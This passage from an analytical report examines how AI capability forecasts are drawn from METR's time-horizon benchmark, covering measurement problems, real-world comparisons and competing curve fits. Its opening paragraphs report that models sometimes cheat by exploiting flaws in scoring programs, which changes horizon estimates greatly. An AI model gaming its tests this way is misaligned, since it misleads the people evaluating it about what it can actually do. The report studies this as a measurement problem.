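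When failures are scarce, the horizon estimate also depends heavily on how the researchers classify doubtful runs. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The horizon measures what the model achieved honestly if cheating counts as failure, but may include tasks the model could not do if cheating counts as success. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating, and METR did not consider either figure robust.

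The two values are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. With the β of 0.6 from above, a horizon of 11 hours corresponds to 42% success on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours to 92% (own calculation), so the choice of rule would decide the outcome of about half the runs at that length. The higher value is nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, so METR could have got it only by extending the fitted curve beyond its data. Anyone who plots one of the two values has chosen how to treat cheating, but thechart does not show that choice. A line through points scored under different rules would mix real progress with changes in scoring.

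Making longer tasks is hard. In Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher doubted that her colleagues could create enough new software tasks of the same kind to measure agents through the end of 2026. Cost is one obstacle. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt a task. METR's human testers earned $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, so four attempts at a one-work-month task would cost between $33,000 and $67,000 (own calculation), and some attempts would probably fail.

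METR can't time people on every task, and in the January suite, experts' estimates already replaced measured times for 29% of the tasks. When no one had completed a task, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the estimate as a forecast by the task's creator or another author who knew the task. An error that affects all task lengths alike would raise or lower the whole line. But if experts overestimate times only for the longest tasks, the newest models will seem to have improved faster than they did. Overestimating those times by a factor of two adds one doubling to the newest points and nothing to the old ones.

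### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues summarize their result in the title of METR's November update: the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The extended line is evidence of continued progress, but its newest part depends more on estimates of how long the added tasks would take people.

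The update also includes tasks that need judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

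These results show why one rising line can't represent AI research as a whole. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and works best where a computer can check them automatically. Code and mathematics can often be checked this way, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a faster pace on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

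A score of zero useful designs can't yet be extended into a forecast, because zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis and a single round of tests can't show a trend. The ability could still be far off, or it could appear within one or two generations of models, as other abilities have. But the result does show that models with very long horizons on checkable tasks don't necessarily have similarly long horizons on other tasks.

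METR has also tried a different vertical axis for open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model suggested that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, for each 1% gain in speed.

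Six AI models then worked on the contest's already highly optimized program, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and a single contest is limited evidence. Still, the measure improves on the time horizon in two ways. It counts partial improvement, not just success or failure, and models can't reach the top of the scale as long as the program can be made faster.

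### Witkin's case against the benchmark

Witkin first objects that METR's tasks differ from real work, and he takes most of the evidence from METR itself. A computer scores every task. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and their surroundings hardly change unless the AI changes them. They rarely set tight limits on resources or penalize a single mistake. METR also scored its tasks on 16 signs of "messiness". The average is 3.2 out of 16, and no task scores above 8. Witkin points out that none of the models tested at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the original tasks. He thinks METR should have made that its main result.

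Lee notes that tasks at a real workplace often depend on other tasks and other people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did a task well. Even the messier half of METR's task suite contains little of this.

Witkin's second objection is that models may have seen the answers. HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, has public solutions for about 34% of its tasks. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found that eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. A model that has memorized a solution will look more capable than it is. This distorts the slope only if newer models benefit more than older ones, which is plausible, but Witkin's count doesn't show that they do. His count also describes an older version of the suite, because METR added 73 HCAST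 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 in January 2026.

Witkin is most concerned about how METR obtained the human times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original suite used 286 successful attempts on the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. He calls it unscientific to generalize from so few people to all software engineers. He has a strong case about the height of the line. The problem matters less for the slope, which hardly changed when the reanalysis described earlier allowed for uncertainty in the human times.

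Witkin also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewarded them for being slow. The bonuses he lists reduce this problem but do not remove it. A tester who completed a task received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all testers spent on it, and the fastest also received the full rate multiplied by that average. At a rate of $75 and an average of four hours, someone who stretches the task to six hours earns $600, while the fastest person, finishing in three, earns $675 (own calculation). Testers with no hope of being fastest still had a reason to take longer.

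Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His criticism of the tasks is convincing on that point, and METR's own caution in 2025 supports it. But the objections to the tasks' realism don't show that success on them is unrelated to success at work, and testing whether the two are related would require data from work.

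### Naam's comparison with work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and then Google published such data in 2026, reporting how often AI agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths inside the companies. In November, Naam compared the data with the benchmark. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own, because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools.

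According to Naam, the corresponding benchmark estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. That works out to benchmark horizons of about 6 hours for Google and about 9 hours for OpenAI. Naam also says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay a forecast. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, or 20 to 21 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He writes that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct the benchmark forecast.

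### Whether the two series measure the same thing

Naam calculates the 80% horizons on the benchmark side of his comparison from Epoch index scores, using the five-point rule. These horizons are not METR measurements, and his factors of 33 and 41 include any error in the rule.

The human hours also differ. METR's testers were skilled programmers without special knowledge of the task, and Naam reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the OpenAI and Google hours refer to researchers who know the project, the same task would be rated much shorter there than at METR. Dividing the gap by ten to correct for this leaves a factor of roughly three to four, or about two doublings. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

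METR gives every model the same tasks and has a program score the results, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success on tasks of estimated length, and the work inside a company changes from month to month. Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a team gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring and launching tasks, their success rate is 57%. If three quarters of the tasks are launches the next month, the rate falls to 46%, even though the agents are as good as before. Researchers who trust their agents more may well give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

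OpenAI's published figures allow a partial check of Naam's claim about growth. The table applies METR's formula to the success rates for two ranges of task length, placing each range at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The first two rows are OpenAI's data, and the other two are this report's calculations.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
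| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the length of tasks that models can complete in OpenAI's real work seems to have grown about as fast as on METR's benchmark, but at 80% success it hardly grew at all. Success rates improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length and left its 80% point almost unchanged. The same data can therefore support either Naam's claim of slow growth or the opposite claim, depending on the success rate used.

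The 80% row is fragile because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. If we assume the curve is equally steep in both months, both horizons double about every three and a half months. Naam used OpenAI's fuller monthly series, so his 80% estimate is better supported than the one in the table. But a few months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are not enough to establish a separate long-run trend for real work.

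There is stronger evidence that agents' time horizons are shorter in real research than on benchmarks than that the two grow at different rates. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although that year's models had benchmark horizons of many hours. The data also contradict the strongest version of Witkin's view, since longer tasks were harder for agents in real research too, and success rates rose at both task lengths.

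There is also evidence that agents can do more than a simple reading of their time horizons suggests when the work has a very exact specification. Planned Obsolescence mentions agents that largely built a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), which would take people weeks or months. A single agent can therefore be far ahead of METR's line on one project and far behind it on another of the same length.

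For a forecast of automated AI research, the kinds of work agents do worst may matter more than the average, because people still have to do whatever agents can't. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A threshold such as "one month of human work" doesn't specify which kinds of work the month includes.

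## Fitting different curves to the same points

Even if a chart's vertical axis measures the right thing, the chart's author still has to choose the shape of the curve. Several shapes usually pass close to the points for all the models released so far, but they can reach the same milestone in 2029, in 2032 or never.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve with ceiling K and inflection point t₀ starts out like the exponential

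x(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

Someone who has only early points will find x and extend it. To see how far off the extension is, write the logistic curve y in terms of x:

1/y = 1/x + 1/K

While x is small compared with K, the last term hardly matters and y nearly equals x. Solving for the ratio of the two curves gives

x / y = 1 / (1 − y/K)

When y is a tenth of its ceiling K, the exponential is only 11% too high. It isn't too high by a factor of two until the inflection point, where y is half of K. The last column of the table shows how long this takes if the quantity initially doubled every four months (own calculation).

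| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic | Months since a tenth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 13 |
| 75% | 4 | 19 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 |

In its March 2026 analysis, METR describes the uncertainty in a model's time horizon that comes from the choice of tasks as "often a factor of 2 in both directions". If a new model's horizon is half of what the exponential implies, growth may have reached the middle of an S-curve, or measurement error may explain the gap.

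Having many points helps less than one might expect, because the fitted line moves towards them. For example, thirteen error-free points might lie on a logistic curve, spaced one initial doubling time apart, with the last at the inflection point. A straight line fitted to their logarithms is 38% too high at the last point and within 16% of all the others (own calculation). The line looks like a good fit, although the percentage growth rate has halved by the last point.

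Early points are an even worse guide to the height of the ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives the ceiling as K = y / (1 − y/x). If the latest value is 10% below the exponential, the ceiling is ten times that value. If it is 5% below, the ceiling is twenty times that value, and if it is on or above the exponential, the formula gives no ceiling. One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve to its horizons is that small differences in the early data can lead to very different ceilings.

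### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists have the same problem, even though their data are much better because health authorities count cases every day. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic while the epidemic is still spreading.

The standard epidemic model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. One study added a group for susceptible people in lockdown and fitted the model to Spain's active COVID-19 cases up to March 29, 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth at a new rate. The lockdown produced a peak in only 26% of the simulated futures.

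Cases peaked around April 18. That doesn't prove the 26% wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on March 30, which the researchers think may have helped.

Castro and colleagues found that the uncertainty remained even with error-free data. They generated case counts from their own model, using settings under which the lockdown fails, and then fitted the model to the growth phase of this artificial epidemic. The possible futures again varied widely, and the lockdown worked in 3% of them. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

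The model that Castro and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2020 also shows that a curve can bend without heading toward a ceiling. A lockdown bends the curve whether it stops the epidemic or only slows it. If it only slows the epidemic, a new, slower exponential follows. Similarly, a few AI models below the trend line could mark a lower growth rate that continues for years.

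Turning points are easier to find after they have happened. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in the Toronto area in 2003, found that its method could detect them five to ten days later. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final number of cases in Brazil's Zika outbreaks stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

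### An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) nonetheless fits a logistic curve to METR's data. It uses the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. When Kwa and colleagues tried a logistic curve, they found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on June 6, 2025, eight months before their preprint came out. A later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

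On METR's original suite, o3 (released in April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (released in July 2025) had a horizon of 109 minutes. The fitted curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at twice that, about 3 hours 20 minutes (own estimate).

Ge and colleagues got this result by applying least squares to the horizons themselves, while METR applies it to their logarithms. Suppose a curve misses both GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Codex Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 20%. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses count about equally. On the raw scale, the miss for Codex Max is about 5,200 times as large, and after squaring it counts 27 million times as much (own calculation).

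When a curve is fitted to the raw minutes, the last few models determine its shape almost alone. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Codex Max, the horizons METR lists for the leading models are 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, a fairly steady rise over nine months that looks like the middle of an S-curve. METR's measurement errors are closer to a constant factor across models than to a constant number of minutes, so it is better to fit the logarithms of the horizons.

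The researchers compared five curves by their mean squared error on the raw horizons. The table's last column is the square root of that error, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 |
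| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic seems to fit far better than the others, but it is the only one of the five curves fitted by minimizing this error. METR's line was fitted by minimizing the error in the logarithms, and the two-part curves by maximizing the likelihood of the results on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. For example, the two-part exponential in the bottom row becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's when its reasoning part is set to almost zero, so it could have had an error of about 340 or less. Its error is eight times that because it was fitted to maximize likelihood instead.

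The two-part curves come from an argument about causes. Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes mainly from training larger models on more data. Reasoning comes from training models to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. If each ability follows its own S-curve, reasoning can start to rise as base ability levels off, and the product of the two curves can look exponential for years. In the logistic version, the inflection point is November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless developers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

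The researchers also prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves levels off after the last inflection point. In that simplified case, however, growth slows at every inflection point, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter.

Later models soon passed the 200-minute ceiling. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, at 289 minutes, but the model was not among the 15 and its confidence interval started well below 200 minutes, so the result wasn't decisive. On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6. Its corrected horizon of 12 hours is about 3.6 times the ceiling, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, exceeds the ceiling. The two-part curve was also too low, because it was still following METR's seven-month line, which was then at roughly three hours (own calculation). Mythos Preview followed with at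 least 16 hours. Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that forecasters saw too early.

These results rule out a ceiling near 200 minutes but not one at 200 hours. Anyone can refit a logistic curve to the longer series and get a later inflection point. Ge and colleagues' own curve proved more fragile than the exponential they criticized, though they had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

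### Four curves that fit about equally well

Jonas Moss compared curves more evenly in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Like Nguyen and Fithian, he used item-response theory, but he estimated the AIs' abilities together with their trend, so that ability depends directly on the release date. He tried four shapes for that trend:

- a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially
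- a quadratic curve, which makes it grow superexponentially
- a power law, which allows growth slower or faster than exponential
- an S-curve, on which ability approaches a ceiling

All four fits used the same test results and fitting method. Moss then scored how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. The scores differed by at most about six points, and he considers the four fits equally good. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one work-month and of 125 years, with the 95% interval in brackets. He takes the 125-year figure from the AI Futures Project, as a possible threshold for fully automated coding.

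| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling give dates that differ by at most ten months for a one-month horizon and by up to 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The straight-line result puts the earliest plausible date for that longer horizon at about June 2031, but the quadratic curve's interval begins almost three years earlier. Each interval assumes that its curve has the right shape. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

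The straight-line dates are easy to check by hand. Moss finds a doubling time of 4.3 months for that curve. If a work-month has 167 hours and a work-year has 2,000, going from one work-month to 125 work-years takes 10.5 doublings, or 45 months. Counting from September 2028 gives June 2032, a month before his date.

The power law could have bent either way, and an upward bend fit the data better. An S-curve fits just as well because it also bends upward in its first half, so the same points are compatible with growth that keeps accelerating and with growth that is about to level off. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

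The choice of curve matters more here than the choice of success rate. Setting the threshold at 80% success on a randomly chosen task moves the projected date for a 125-year horizon from July 2032 to August 2034 on the straight line, and by just a year on the quadratic curve. Moss's 80% horizons are also disputed. They are much shorter than METR's, but a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model of his own gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

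Moss at first used only the results from METR's January 2026 suite. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best, and expected most of the other curves to fit the earlier trend badly.

Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. The longer series has a kink in mid-2024, around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that no single smooth curve fits well, so Moss prefers to leave out the older models. That is defensible for a short forecast, but it means assuming that the growth rate since the kink will last.

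### The effect of the start date

Even people who agree that the growth is exponential will forecast different dates if they fit the curve to data starting in different years. The growth factors and waiting times in the table are our own calculations and start from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
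| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 23 months | 47 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months | 20 months |

The start date made little difference in early 2025, when METR reported that, excluding very short tasks, growth since 2023 was within 11% of growth since 2019. By January 2026, the doubling time on the new suite for models released since 2023 was 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the old figure of 207 days.

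Part of the change comes from the new tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211, so the pace may not have changed. When METR switched suites, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes a line fitted to them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall.

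The shortest doubling time, 89 days, is also based on the least data. It uses only the models released since 2024, out of the 11 frontier models METR measured on its new suite, and METR gives no interval for it. Choosing 2024 as the start after seeing that growth was fastest since then biases the estimate towards a shorter doubling time.

### Did the pace change in 2024?

At least three patterns of growth could explain why later start dates give shorter doubling times. Growth may have been superexponential all along. It may have switched from one exponential to a faster one. Or there may have been one temporary speedup that raised the level, with growth then returning to its old pace.

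Epoch AI tested eight curves in April 2026 on four measures, including its own Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's horizons. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the results of later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. This is a harder test than fitting all the points at once, because it scores each curve only on data that wasn't used to fit it.

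Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best fit on the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is about two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concludes that progress sped up but does not commit to an exact rate.

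The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, and six of them cannot slow down. The test is therefore good evidence that progress was faster after 2024 than before, but it doesn't show whether an S-curve would have predicted the later models just as well.

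The cause is also less certain than the speed-up. Step-by-step reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* dates the change in both METR's horizons and the Capabilities Index to early 2024, but the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out that September. If growth sped up that early, reasoning can't have started it. Only two of the 15 models used by Ge and colleagues, GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out between January and September 2024, so it is hard to date the change from METR's chart.

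That post's author expects the seven-month pace to return in 2026 or 2027. He thinks developers were quickly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and that the faster growth will end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their computing power. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have produced. One commenter saw signs of a slowdown in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3.

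Measurement error may explain some of the acceleration. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite. In March, it found that 80% of estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high, so the newest horizons are probably too long. One method suggests a correction of about 30% for frontier models, but METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

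Most of the acceleration remains even after the largest correction. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes on the new suite. That is 5.7 doublings in 18 months, or about one every three months. Cutting the Opus 4.5 figure by 60% slows this to about one every four months (own calculation), which is still much faster than one every seven months.

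### Superexponential trends in older technologies

Longer records of technological progress might settle which shape is right. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analyzes six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, three measuring performance and three measuring performance per dollar. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. The paper includes only technologies that beat everything before them, much as METR plots the leading models.

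They used a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time keeps getting shorter and y reaches infinity at a finite date. With λ at −1, for instance, the curve is a simple hyperbola. The researchers rejected the exponential because λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series.

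Nagy and colleagues could not say which curve should replace the single exponential. They compared a hyperbolic curve, two exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. They scored the curves with a measure that penalizes extra parameters. The joined exponentials beat the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. All the curves were close together over the period with data, but they diverged wildly when extended by a few decades. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolic curves reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

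Nagy and colleagues are wary of fitting breaks and quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who warned that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They let an algorithm place the break to avoid this bias, but point out that a trend which has changed once may change again. If there was a break in 2024, as suspected, the trend since then may also change.

The study gives little support to the idea of an early S-curve in AI, because the growth rates in all six series rose over the long run. It also gives little support to any particular superexponential forecast. If a century of records isn't enough to distinguish an accelerating curve from two joined exponentials, seven years of AI models probably isn't either. The researchers add that something must interrupt a hyperbolic trend before it reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic curve will eventually fail even if it fits the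 past extremely well.

### What a fair comparison of curves requires

All candidate curves should be fitted to the same points, using the same measure of error. For time horizons, that error should be measured in logarithms, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is roughly a constant factor. If one author fits raw minutes and another fits logarithms, their curves may differ even when the authors agree on everything else.

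Curves should be tested on data that came later than the data used to fit them. A curve with more parameters will nearly always match past points better, even if its shape is wrong. Moss's score only partly corrects for this, because it tests a curve on single results left out from all over the series. It therefore measures how well the curve fills gaps rather than how well it predicts the results of models that don't exist yet.

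A simpler curve can predict left-out data better than a more flexible one. METR compared ways of fitting AIs' success rates to task length, leaving out one family of tasks at a time. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI predicted the left-out results better than METR's standard version, which gives each AI its own slope.

The candidate curves have to include some that slow down as well as some that speed up. An author who fits an S-curve should state its ceiling and inflection point, with an interval for each, so that readers can tell when a new model exceeds the ceiling. The author should also show results for several start dates side by side, preferably with a reason for the main start date that doesn't depend on the forecast it produces.

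It also helps to work out when the candidate curves will differ by more than the measurement error. Starting from the same point, lines with doubling times of 89 and 207 days differ by a factor of two after five months, and lines with doubling times of 131 and 207 days do so after a year. On Moss's mean dates, the quadratic curve reaches 167 hours in November 2027, when his straight line is at about 33 hours (own calculations). By then METR should be able to tell the two apart, if it has enough tasks of that length.

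Until then, a forecaster has to keep every curve that passes the tests and decide how much weight to give each one. The weights have to come from knowledge of what drives the growth, because the points don't determine them. A forecaster without that knowledge has to use a default, such as the Lindy rule, which Astral Codex Ten recommends to people who treat AI as a black box.

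## How error grows with distance, and how earlier AI projections turned out

Even a forecaster who has settled on an exponential curve knows its doubling time only roughly. Because the wait for a threshold is a number of doublings, that number multiplies any error in the doubling time:

error in the wait = doublings needed × error in the doubling time

The earlier table started from a 16-hour horizon. The next table extends it to 125 work-years and adds the gap between the slowest and fastest of METR's three doubling times (own calculation).

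| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 131 days | Wait at 207 days | Slowest minus fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 23 months | 13 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.9 years | 27 months |
| 125 work-years | 13.9 | 3.4 years | 5.0 years | 7.9 years | 54 months |

A twofold error in the starting value shifts every projected date by only one doubling time, or about four months at 131 days. For a work-month, that matters slightly more than the statistical error in the slope. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days around the 131-day figure puts the work-month 12 to 18 months away, or about three months either side of the middle. For 125 work-years, the same interval gives 4.1 to 6.1 years, or about a year either side, so the four-month shift matters much less.

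The errors look much larger when predicting how capable AI will be on a given date. After three years, a 16-hour horizon grows to about 630 hours (just under four work-months) at the slowest of the three rates, 2.6 work-years at the middle rate, and 41 work-years at the fastest (own calculation). These levels differ by a factor of 130, compared with 2.3 for the dates in the table.

### A formula for the error

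These calculations treat growth as perfectly regular once the doubling time is known. Real series also wander. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how far forecasts should miss when they do. They studied the costs of technologies, many of which fall exponentially, as Moore's law describes for computer chips. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost, y, changes every year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n:

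y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so if the cost falls unusually far one year, the next year's change starts from the new, lower level. A forecaster who fits a line by least squares usually assumes instead that each deviation is temporary and the next point will be back near the line.

In Farmer and Lafond's method, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m years and extends the series from its latest value. The error τ years ahead then has two parts:

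error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of τ future shocks

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The estimate of μ is an average over m years, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the slope error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The future shocks are independent of one another, so their variances add up to τ × K². The total is

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

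The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly. The second term comes from uncertainty about the slope. It grows with the square of the distance because the same slope error recurs in every year of the forecast, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

METR's record covers about seven years, so m = 7. The variance is then 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 times K² one year ahead and 7 + 49/7 = 14 times K² seven years ahead. The variance grows by a factor of 12.25, so the typical error grows by the square root of that, or 3.5. Fourteen years ahead, the typical error is about six times the one-year error.

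Under this model, the best estimate of μ is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The points in between cancel out, so adding more AI models to the same seven years wouldn't make the slope more certain, and only a longer record would. Starting the fit in 2024 leaves a two-year record. With the same yearly shocks, the typical error seven years ahead is then 1.5 times as large as with a seven-year record (own calculation). A forecaster may still prefer the short record if the pace changed in 2024, but the interval will be wider.

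Under the model, it also makes sense to extend a trend from its newest point, whereas Kwa and colleagues extended theirs from the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that their method forecast costs more accurately on average, especially over short distances. The choice is harder on METR's chart because a high newest point may be a measurement error rather than a lasting advance that the forecast should include.

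### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date for years whose outcome is already known. From yearly cost or price data for 66 technologies, they kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Most are chemicals, but they also include transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and milk. They based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes and made every forecast the data allowed up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in total.

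The errors grew with distance in much the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. One likely reason is that shocks come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a parameter θ, which carries part of each year's shock over into the next year. It replaces τ + τ²/m with

−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

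A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors at nearly all distances. With that value and m = 7, the typical error at seven years is 4.6 times the error at one year, not 3.5 times (own calculation). The errors match in size partly because the researchers chose θ to make them match. Direct estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. But adjusting one parameter could not have produced a match at 20 different distances if the errors had grown in some other way.

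Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked far ahead. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and there were fewer data for longer ones.

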